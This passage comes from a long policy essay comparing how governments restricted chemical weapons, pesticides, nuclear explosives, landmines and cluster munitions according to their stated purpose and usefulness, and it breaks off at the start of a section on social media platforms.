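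Schrader's benign intent in making tabun did not protect it from the later ban on chemical weapons. The army had repurposed it within months, and no farmer had ever bought it. Amiton is a better test because it reached the market and was toxic enough to interest weapons laboratories. It was sold for a benign purpose, but this did not keep it on the market, since few growers had come to depend on it. ICI itself chose to withdraw it, so the withdrawal does not count as restraint.

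### The purpose-based rule

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It now has 193 members, which must destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The negotiators could not simply list forbidden substances, because waterworks need chlorine and plastics manufacturers need phosgene, both of which armies used as weapons in the First World War. Chemists can also invent poisons that are not on any list.

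The negotiators therefore adopted a purpose-based rule. The treaty text published by the OPCW, the treaty's enforcement body in The Hague, counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The types and quantities of the chemicals must also be consistent with the purpose.

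This condition about types and quantities makes intent easier to check, because inspectors can infer it from the chemicals a firm holds. For example, a pest-control firm with a few hundred litres of insecticide can show sales records that account for it. If the firm has a hundred times as much as it has ever sold, or has put some of it into artillery shells, pest control no longer explains the stock.

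Under this rule, police may use tear gas on rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. Doctors may still treat cancer with nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas, as they have since the 1940s. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists, but Syrian forces broke the treaty when they dropped it on towns.

The rule also covers new poisons. Soviet chemists secretly developed a group of nerve agents called Novichoks, which governments did not add to the treaty's lists until 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. The attack was already illegal because the definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on the lists.

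Inspectors use the lists, which the treaty calls schedules, to decide where to look. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and it includes amiton. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene. Companies that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals must declare them through their governments, and OPCW inspectors visit some of their sites. They also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, which include most insecticides. Before the Covid pandemic they inspected 241 industrial sites a year.

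The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the burden of proof on the holder of a Schedule 1 chemical such as sarin, and nobody has to show that a particular stock has hurt anyone. For an ordinary insecticide, the holder's stated purpose is normally enough unless the quantity or other evidence contradicts it.

*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the treaty also promotes peaceful chemistry. This helped win over an industry that might have fought it. The main trade association of American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty, whose trade restrictions would have hurt its members' exports if the United States had not joined. The same companies would have opposed a ban on toxic chemicals that applied regardless of their purpose.

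### Where checks on intent fail

Inspectors mostly check what governments have declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the country's declared stockpile. Koblentz notes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons anyway. In August 2026, after Assad's overthrow, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from undeclared stocks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

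Some permitted purposes, such as law enforcement, are also vague. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. In 2021 the treaty's members decided that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

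The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already used similar wording. Its members may not develop or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the convention has no inspectors, and after joining, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme, partly behind an organization that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

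Inspections might not have caught this programme even if the treaty had provided for them. A laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a small sample in days, so inspectors can infer little about its purpose from the quantity it stores. A purpose-based rule works better for chemicals because making a militarily useful amount takes large equipment and tonnes of raw material.

### Two death tolls

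Nerve agents have killed far fewer people than pesticides. Most nerve agent victims died in Iraq's attacks during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Estimates of the Iranian soldiers killed by nerve agents range from a few thousand to about 20,000. In 1988 Iraq attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with mustard gas and nerve agents, killing 3,200 to 5,000 people. Estimates of deaths from the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus range from about 280 to more than 1,700. A Japanese cult killed about 20 people in two sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995. Together with smaller incidents, these figures give a total of roughly 7,000 to 27,000 deaths. The range is wide mostly because estimates for the war with Iran vary so much.

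For pesticides, most estimates cover a single year. Gunnell, Eddleston and colleagues (2007) estimated in *The global distribution of fatal pesticide self-poisoning* that about 258,000 people a year died this way, with a plausible range of 234,000 to 326,000. They reviewed published studies to find the share of suicides that involved pesticides in each region, then applied those shares to the number of suicides there. Correcting for the many suicides missing from India's official statistics raised their estimate to about 372,000.

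A later review, published in 2017 by Emma Mew and colleagues, used a similar approach for 2010 to 2014 and found about 110,000 deaths a year, or 168,000 with a correction for India. Much of the fall came from China, where suicide rates dropped as people left the countryside. *Self-poisoning with pesticides in Jiangsu Province, China* cites figures showing that pesticide poisoning accounts for anywhere from 0.9 percent of suicides in Europe to 48.3 percent in the Western Pacific.

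These counts include every kind of pesticide, and nobody has a reliable worldwide figure for organophosphates alone. But even if organophosphates caused only a tenth of the deaths in Mew's lower estimate, they would kill 11,000 people a year, and their toll would pass the highest total for nerve agents within three years.

Unintentional poisonings are harder to count. In 2020 Wolfgang Boedeker and colleagues combined surveys with official death records and estimated 385 million cases a year, including mild ones, and about 11,000 deaths. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, despite the authors' objections, because of doubts about how they had converted survey answers into annual figures. This criticism applies mainly to the number of cases, because the estimate of deaths relied more on official records. Those records probably miss many poisonings far from hospitals.

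### Sri Lanka's bans

In 1995, Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates, about 47 deaths per 100,000 people, and most of these suicides involved pesticides. By then the government had phased out imports of the pesticides in the World Health Organization's most toxic classes, many of which were organophosphates. It banned another widely used insecticide in 1998 and several more pesticides between 2008 and 2011.

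The suicide rate had halved by 2005. A separate study led by Gunnell found about 19,800 fewer suicides in the ten years after 1995 than in the ten years before. By 2015 the rate had fallen by about 70 percent from its peak. Duleeka Knipe and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the bans had saved 93,000 lives over 20 years, at a direct cost to the government of less than $50 per life. They assumed the rate would otherwise have stayed near its peak, which can't be verified.

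There is still good evidence that the bans caused most of the fall. Gunnell's team found that the decline did not follow changes in unemployment, alcohol use, divorce or the civil war. Hospital records show that people continued to poison themselves, but more of them survived. Many people who attempt suicide act during a short crisis, and most of those who survive do not later die by suicide. Replacing a pesticide with a less toxic one therefore saves lives even if nothing else on the farm changes.

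The bans did not noticeably reduce harvests. In 2008 Gamini Manuweera and colleagues compared Sri Lanka's crop yields before and after the bans, and its rice yields with those of neighbouring countries, and found no drop they could attribute to the bans. Manuweera ran the office that registered pesticides, so he was not a neutral judge, but a large loss would have shown up in official harvest figures. Farmers could switch to less toxic insecticides that were already on sale. In 2021, by contrast, Sri Lanka abruptly banned imports of all synthetic fertilizers and pesticides, and rice production fell by about a fifth within six months. Most of that loss probably came from the lack of fertilizer.

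Sri Lankan officials chose which products to ban by how toxic they were, and did not have to judge anyone's intent. A purpose-based rule could not have prevented these deaths, because the farmer bought the insecticide to kill insects and the purpose changed only when someone in the household was in despair.

### Chlorpyrifos

Chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate insecticide, has been on sale since 1965. Researchers have linked long-term exposure to lower birth size, some cancers and harm to children's developing brains. In 2021 the European Union proposed adding it to the Stockholm Convention, the treaty that restricts DDT. The treaty's expert committee agreed that chlorpyrifos persists, builds up in living things and travels long distances, and recommended a ban with seven exemptions.

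In May 2025 governments agreed to the ban on chlorpyrifos but raised the number of exemptions to 22, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. Eighteen cover particular crops and their pests, and the other four cover locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and borers and termites in building foundations. Under the full list, which the Dutch government printed in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag van Stockholm inzake persistente organische verontreinigende stoffen* (2026), farmers may spray cabbages against the diamondback moth, onions against root grubs, and soya beans against ten different pests.

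Many governments said they needed the exemptions for food security and had no alternatives they knew would work in their conditions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Critics replied that asking for exemptions at the final meeting let governments avoid the expert committee's review. Some farmers surely lacked good substitutes, but without a review nobody could tell which ones.

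Chlorpyrifos also had organized supporters. AgriBusiness Global's *India* describes how India's association of pesticide manufacturers led the opposition to the ban with the Indian government's support. The European Union adopted the ban in June 2026 without any exemptions because it no longer approved chlorpyrifos for any use, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 30.6.2026 amending Regulation (EU) 2019/1021* (2026). India and the European Union had the same scientific assessment of the same insecticide, with the same stated purpose, but differed in how many farmers and firms still depended on it.

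The exemptions last five years, but governments can ask for more time. At the same 2025 meeting, South Korea obtained four more years for other banned chemicals in firefighting foam. The chlorpyrifos decision sets no limit on quantities, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires the amount held to fit its purpose. An official who finds a drum of chlorpyrifos in a country with an exemption will have trouble telling whether the farmer means to spray it legally on cabbages or illegally on lettuce.

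The ban took effect on 9 October 2026 for countries that had not opted out, according to the Dutch publication. Governments were less willing to act on trade. Days after agreeing to the ban, they failed to add chlorpyrifos to the Rotterdam Convention, under which exporters of listed chemicals must respect an importing country's decision to refuse them. Many countries, including Sri Lanka, supported the listing, but Russia, Belarus, India and Ecuador were among those that opposed it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. PAN Europe's *One world, one standard* (2026) reports that in November 2026 campaign groups were still urging governments to keep an earlier promise to phase out highly hazardous pesticides in farming.

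### Mustard gas and leaded gasoline

In *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024), Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport and technology, compares mustard gas with leaded gasoline. In 1913 a flask of mustard gas broke in a Berlin laboratory and put an English chemist in hospital for two months. His German colleague reported the accident. The German army used mustard gas in 1917, and governments outlawed chemical weapons in 1925, which Miller counts as twelve years from recognition to prohibition. Leaded gasoline stayed in general use for fifty years after experts warned against it. Miller argues that mustard gas was banned sooner because the world recognized that it had never had any purpose except destruction.

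Miller's dates are open to challenge. Chemists had described the blisters that mustard gas causes in 1860, and the German chemist Victor Meyer studied its toxicity in 1886. Counting from Meyer's work gives 39 years instead of twelve. There was also an earlier ban, which came before the first use of mustard gas. In 1899 many governments, including Germany's, promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread harmful gases, and they broke that promise during the First World War.

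The 1925 agreement, the Geneva Protocol, banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let governments go on making and storing them. Many countries reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. Italy had already ratified the Protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, as had Iraq when it used chemical weapons against Iran. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

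Comparing similar endpoints makes the difference much smaller. The table keeps Miller's 1913 starting date for mustard gas and uses William Mansfield Clark's October 1922 letter for leaded gasoline.

| Endpoint | Mustard gas | Leaded gasoline |
|---|---|---|
| First binding limit after the warning | Geneva Protocol takes effect, 1928: 15 years | New York City bans sales, 1924: 2 years |
| First lasting limit | The same | EPA limits to protect health, 1973: 51 years |
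| Near-total ban | Chemical Weapons Convention takes effect, 1997: 84 years | United States bans leaded road fuel, 1996: 73 years |
| End of declared stocks or of sales for cars | 2023: 110 years | 2021: 98 years |

Miller is right that the first lasting limit came sooner for mustard gas than for leaded fuel, by 36 years. That limit, a ban on use, was a serious one because mustard gas mostly injures people when someone uses it. But a government that kept its stock could quickly break its promise, and the near-total ban took slightly longer for mustard gas than for leaded fuel. Comparing the near-total bans is somewhat unfair, because a treaty needs many governments to agree, while the American ban on leaded fuel needed only one.

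### Scale, military value and the victims

Insecticides kill more people than nerve agents because they are much easier to get, so the difference in death tolls does not show that governments restrain insecticides too little. Farmers use more than 3 million tonnes of pesticide ingredients every year, and many keep them at home. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the treaty, and armies kept them in guarded depots. If nerve agents were as easy to get, they would kill far more people than insecticides do. Insecticides also protect harvests, so judging the restrictions fairly would require comparing each product with its substitutes, as Sri Lankan officials did.

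The treaty only partly explains the low toll from nerve agents. Germany held back its tabun because it feared retaliation. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had old stockpiles that were expensive to guard and of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. Both countries also had nuclear weapons, so they lost little by giving up gas. Nerve agents' doubtful military value may explain the ban just as well as their hostile purpose does. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the treaty, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. All three have had reasons to think chemical weapons might be useful against a neighbour.

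Who the victims were probably mattered too. Gas injured about a million soldiers in the First World War, many of them from the countries that wrote the Geneva Protocol. When Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, the United Nations Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no sanctions for it. The weapons had the same hostile purpose in both wars, but the governments that could have punished Iraq had little sympathy for Iran.

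Most people who die from pesticides live in rural Asia and have little political influence. They die one at a time, and officials can easily see a suicide as a private tragedy unrelated to what the local shop sells. Sri Lanka banned specific products after doctors and pesticide officials worked out which ones were killing people. They had no large group of injured veterans supporting them, but they faced less resistance than if they had tried to ban all insecticides, because farmers could still buy effective alternatives.

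## Nuclear explosives, for war and for peaceful works

A nuclear explosive releases as much energy in about a millionth of a second as thousands or millions of tons of ordinary explosive. Two of them killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so their danger was clear from the start. Nine countries nevertheless hold about 12,000 warheads, which suggests that obvious destructiveness does not make a technology easy to restrain. American and Soviet engineers also spent three decades trying to dig canals and free natural gas with similar devices, so the same kind of explosive can be compared under two stated purposes.

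### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with the bomb when it first proposed international control. Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency, rejected the idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their finding that there was "no prospect for security" in a system that relied only on inspection and similar police methods. Much of the mining, refining and reactor work behind a power station is also a step towards a bomb, so inspectors would have had to judge what each government intended to do with its plants.

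The report proposed to make that judgement unnecessary. An international Atomic Development Authority would be the sole owner of the technology and would develop its peaceful uses, as the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* describes. A dangerous plant owned by a country would then break the rules, whatever the country said it was for. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report also called for the authority's staff to be at the forefront of the field, because people who only enforced the rules would not know enough to recognize a threat.

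Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He told the delegates that "the terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them," in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before settling the controls, while the United States wanted the controls first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes six months of debate in which neither side changed its position. On 31 December the Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its veto, abstained from the vote on the ground that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Americans thought Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe, and their own army was shrinking fast, so they kept their bombs and built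 more.

Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. Both governments knew how destructive the weapon was, which also made them unwilling to go without it.

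### Nuclear arms control up to 2026

In June 1945, before the first test, a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck warned the American government that using the bomb would start an arms race. Apart from a 1959 treaty that kept nuclear explosions out of Antarctica, the first lasting limit was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The warning lag to that limit was 18 years, a little shorter than for DDT and much longer than the four years for CFCs in spray cans. A near-total ban has still not followed after 81 years. More than 70 countries, none of which has nuclear weapons, have joined a 2017 treaty that prohibits them.

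American and Soviet leaders limited their missiles in a series of treaties starting in 1972, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to its present level. Most of that drop came as the Cold War ended, when both sides had far more warheads than they had a use for.

The last of those treaties, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that its expiry left the two countries without a bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades, and mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits during negotiations, but President Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial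 from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament. The American government wanted a new agreement that included China.

Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The three presidents repeated an older pledge that nobody can win a nuclear war and that countries must never start one, and they promised a dialogue on reducing risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on cutting arsenals. China has always refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association points out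 that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Baruch has been wrong on that point so far. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, though some scholars also credit a moral taboo. The taboo may be weak. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 percent of American respondents approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

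### Landmines and cluster munitions

Two bans on less powerful weapons seemed for years to show that public horror could work. In 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, which victims set off by stepping on them. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A 2008 convention banned cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many of the bomblets fail to explode until someone picks them up.

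Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had cited Russia's aggression and the need to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025). They also promised to keep protecting civilians in war.

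On the same day, Estonia's minister said that the country's military saw no need for landmines and had no plans to stockpile or use them (Euronews, 2025). Estonia may have left mainly out of solidarity with its neighbours. Finland was more definite about wanting mines, and Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, criticizes how many it intends to buy.

Ukraine cannot legally leave the treaty while it is at war, but in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The United States never joined, and in December 2025 its defence secretary removed the previous administration's geographical limits on American mines, Abramson writes. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines*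 (2026).

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. The convention's *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025) calls this step unprecedented. Lithuania's formal notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Lithuania* (2024), says that the country had never made, stored or used these weapons. It had signed early in the hope that its neighbours would follow, but one country in the region had stayed out, invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely. Lithuania now wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools" and argued that newer designs, which destroy themselves if they fail to go off, are safer for civilians.

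That argument resembles the case for a useful civil product, since both combine a good aim with a promise that the latest version does less harm. Governments nearly always describe their own weapons as protection, so even an openly destructive device can have an attractive stated purpose.

Soldiers disagree about how useful cluster munitions are. The charity Humanity & Inclusion cites reports that American forces in the 2003 Iraq war had to halt advances for fear of setting off their own unexploded bomblets. It also cites reports that one army division later listed a type of cluster munition among the war's "losers". But a treaty depends on what governments believe about a weapon, and after 2022 Lithuania's government believed it needed cluster munitions.

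### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that atomic energy should be used for farming, medicine and electricity as well as war. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries, trained their scientists and declassified much of the science. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear power and checks that nobody diverts its materials to weapons.

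The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this approach into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they received recognition in Article IV of their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five countries that had tested a bomb also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

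When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was written, many engineers expected nuclear blasts to become a normal construction tool. Article V therefore promised that countries with nuclear explosives would share any peaceful benefits of such blasts with the other members, cheaply and without discrimination. But only the nuclear powers could own the devices, because the treaty forbids other members to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices".

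The treaty allows reactors for peaceful purposes but bans nuclear explosives whatever their purpose. Inspectors can weigh a reactor's fuel and account for the plutonium it produces, which gives them some evidence of what a government is doing, while a finished explosive would give them none.

The rule for reactors has had a mixed record. Trager notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that critics blame the sharing of civil technology for weapons programmes that would not otherwise have existed. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civil nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that the link is weaker than most people think, because a civil programme also attracts foreign attention and gives a government more to lose from sanctions. Both can be right, since a civil programme can make a bomb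 easier to build while also making the attempt riskier. Nuclear power also supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, so it has users who would defend it.

### Digging with nuclear explosives

The United States named its programme for peaceful nuclear explosions Project Plowshare, after the biblical phrase about beating swords into ploughshares. It carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. A device buried at the right depth throws out a crater, and a row of craters makes a channel. A device buried much deeper shatters the rock without breaking the surface, and trapped natural gas can then flow through the cracks to a well.

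The Soviet programme started later but grew much larger. Milo Nordyke, a physicist who had worked on Plowshare, counted 122 Soviet blasts between 1965 and 1988. Many sent shock waves through the ground so that geologists could map what lay beneath. The table gives each yield in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

| Blast | Aim | Yield | Result |
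|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan, Nevada, 1962 | Test of excavation | 104 | Crater 390 metres wide, fallout as far as Iowa |
| Chagan, Kazakhstan, 1965 | Reservoir | 140 | A lake, and fallout that reached Japan |
| Urta-Bulak, Uzbekistan, 1966 | Sealing a burning gas well | 30 | Put out a fire that had burned for nearly three years |
| Gasbuggy, New Mexico, 1967 | Releasing gas | 29 | More gas, but radioactive |
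| Rio Blanco, Colorado, 1973 | Releasing gas with three devices | About 100 in total | The shattered zones did not join up as planned |

Some of these blasts did what the engineers wanted, but cheaper methods without fallout could do most of the same jobs. Plans for a nuclear-dug harbour in Alaska collapsed in 1962 after Iñupiat villagers and biologists objected. A presidential commission studied blasting a second canal through Central America and advised in 1970 against relying on nuclear explosives. The 1963 treaty was another obstacle because it banned any blast that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that set it off. No company sold the gas, and by one official estimate 25 years of production would have recovered at most 40 percent of what the gas tests cost. In 1974 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to require a statewide vote before any further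 nuclear blast.

Plowshare had few customers but had supporters in the weapons laboratories. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1958 that the programme was meant partly to make world opinion more favourable to weapons tests. The engineers may have been sincere about building canals, but some of those in charge valued the peaceful purpose because it provided cover for weapons testing.

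### Why nobody can tell the blasts apart

A nuclear bomb and a nuclear excavation device work the same way. Ordinary explosives squeeze a piece of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction runs through it, and in larger devices the heat then fuses hydrogen. The shaking depends on the energy released, the depth of the explosion and the type of rock. Seismologists can estimate the yield from a distance, but the shaking is the same whether the device was meant to create a gas well or test a warhead.

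On-site observation is a limited safeguard against using peaceful explosions to develop weapons. Observers could confirm that a borehole leads to a gas field, but the blast would still show the designers whether their device worked. Excavation engineers wanted devices that were slim enough to fit in a borehole and produced little fallout, and a laboratory that learns to build them can use some of that knowledge in weapons. Opening the casing to check the device would reveal its design to the observers.

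Inspectors also cannot infer a country's intent from the number of nuclear explosives it holds, as they do from quantities of chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a single nuclear explosive is enough to destroy a city.

### India's test and the treaties that followed

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, on India's promise to use them for peaceful purposes. Both countries had told India before the test that they would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its case rested on the wording of the supply agreements. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said that the device had been a bomb. India openly tested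 weapons the next year.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the rules for selling nuclear equipment. South Africa had also begun its weapons programme in the early 1970s as research into peaceful explosions for mining. Brazil and Argentina claimed a right to such explosions until 1990. In a 1991 agreement, they gave up all nuclear explosives for as long as nobody could distinguish peaceful devices from military ones.

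The United States and the Soviet Union ran into the same difficulty when they tried to limit their own tests. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but either could have evated that limit by calling a larger test a construction project. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 therefore applied the same limit to individual peaceful blasts. It allowed a group of blasts to total up to 1,500 kilotons if instruments could measure each one separately, and gave the other side the right to send observers when the total exceeded 150 kilotons. Tests to develop new peaceful devices had to take place at the weapons test sites. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after both countries had ended their peaceful explosion programmes.

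Peaceful explosions came up again in the talks on a complete test ban, which began in Geneva in 1994. China wanted an exemption for them, arguing that a developing country should not give up a technology that might prove useful. No other major power still wanted to use it, and some diplomats suspected that China was buying time to finish its weapons tests. China dropped the demand in June 1996 and carried out its last test less than eight weeks later. In return for that concession, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets a future review conference consider peaceful explosions, but only if no member objects and only in a form that brings no military benefit. The treaty has not taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

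### What predicts a successful ban

The legal scholar Sean Watts studied past attempts to ban weapons and identified six features that affect how easily a weapon can be regulated. Armies resist giving up weapons that are effective or already widely deployed. Attempts to ban new weapons have had mixed results. Weapons are hard to ban if field hospitals already know how to treat the wounds they cause. Powerful states often try to ban weapons that would disrupt the existing order, but they rarely succeed. Public notoriety can make a ban easier.

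Rebecca Crootof's list of eight factors overlaps with this one, and adds whether the ban draws a clear line and whether the countries that make the weapon have joined. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth combine the two lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS. They argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, meaning unnecessary suffering, harm to bystanders or danger to stability, and that military value counts most. If governments do want a limit, it still needs a line that everyone understands, some way to see whether others are complying, and preferably few countries whose agreement is essential.

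Their examples support the emphasis on a clear line. Complete bans on exploding bullets and on lasers designed to blind people permanently have mostly held. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in the world wars. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. Armies usually kept to it because they feared the enemy would reply in kind.

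The laser ban also depends on purpose. It prohibits lasers designed to blind permanently but permits "dazzlers", which blind soldiers temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think that rules for new weapons last longer when they refer to what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details soon change. But armies also gave up little by accepting the ban, since dazzlers achieve much the same effect in battle.

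This research is weak because nobody measures military value separately from the outcome. If an army gives up a weapon, scholars may conclude that the weapon had little value, which makes the theory almost impossible to disprove. The recent withdrawals are a better test because they came after the research. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth counted the landmine and cluster-munition bans among the largely successful ones. Three years later mines were no less cruel and the treaty no less clear, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led Russia's neighbours to value mines more. Russia had never accepted the ban, so they could not expect restraint in return.

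### Destructive purpose or low usefulness

Every weapon on these lists has a destructive purpose, so that purpose cannot explain why some bans succeeded and others failed. The weapons' usefulness explains more of the difference. Trager argues the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons, so they worried less about whether others were cheating. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than either, but nothing else deters an enemy as well.

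The two uses of nuclear explosives lead to the same conclusion. The peaceful blasts ended and the warheads remain, the opposite of what we would expect if a good purpose protected a technology from restriction and a bad one invited it. Builders and gas companies had alternatives to nuclear blasts, while governments that rely on nuclear deterrence believe they have no substitute for warheads.

A technology's destructive purpose still has some effect on how it is governed. Scientists don't have to spend years proving that it does harm, as they did with lead and CFCs, and the public understands at once why campaigners oppose it. That seems to have been enough to ban landmines while most European armies thought they could manage without them, but not to keep Russia's neighbours in the treaty once they felt threatened.

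Benign purpose also mattered, even though peaceful explosions had almost no users and delivered little. Negotiators wrote a special article for them in 1968, a whole treaty in 1976 and a clause in 1996. Canada and the United States would not have supplied India with a reactor and heavy water for a declared weapons programme. The weapons laboratories and the governments that wanted to keep a nuclear option had their own reasons to defend the peaceful label, but the label made those interests respectable.

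## Social media

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube let people publish posts and videos, and they earn most of their money from advertising. Their founders said they wanted to bring people together. Critics blame the platforms for spreading lies and ethnic hatred, among other things, but most recent restrictions are meant to protect the mental health of children and teenagers. Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms them, but governments and courts imposed serious limits in 2025 and 2026. This case therefore shows how they treat a well-meant product while its harm is in dispute.

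### A social mission

Facebook applied to sell shares to the public in February 2012. Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, told investors that the company "was built to accomplish a social mission", which was to make the world more open and connected. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines Facebook's 'social mission'* quotes his claim that Facebook made money to build better services, rather than building services to make money. The company then had 845 million monthly users, more than twice as many as two years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). Advertising supplied 85 percent of its 2011 revenue.

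Many people outside the company shared this view of its purpose. In 2009 the US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have cut off protesters in Iran. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive who ran a Facebook page that helped start Egypt's 2011 uprising, said that to liberate a society you just had to give it the internet. By 2015 he had decided he was wrong, because the same tools had later spread rumours and hatred.

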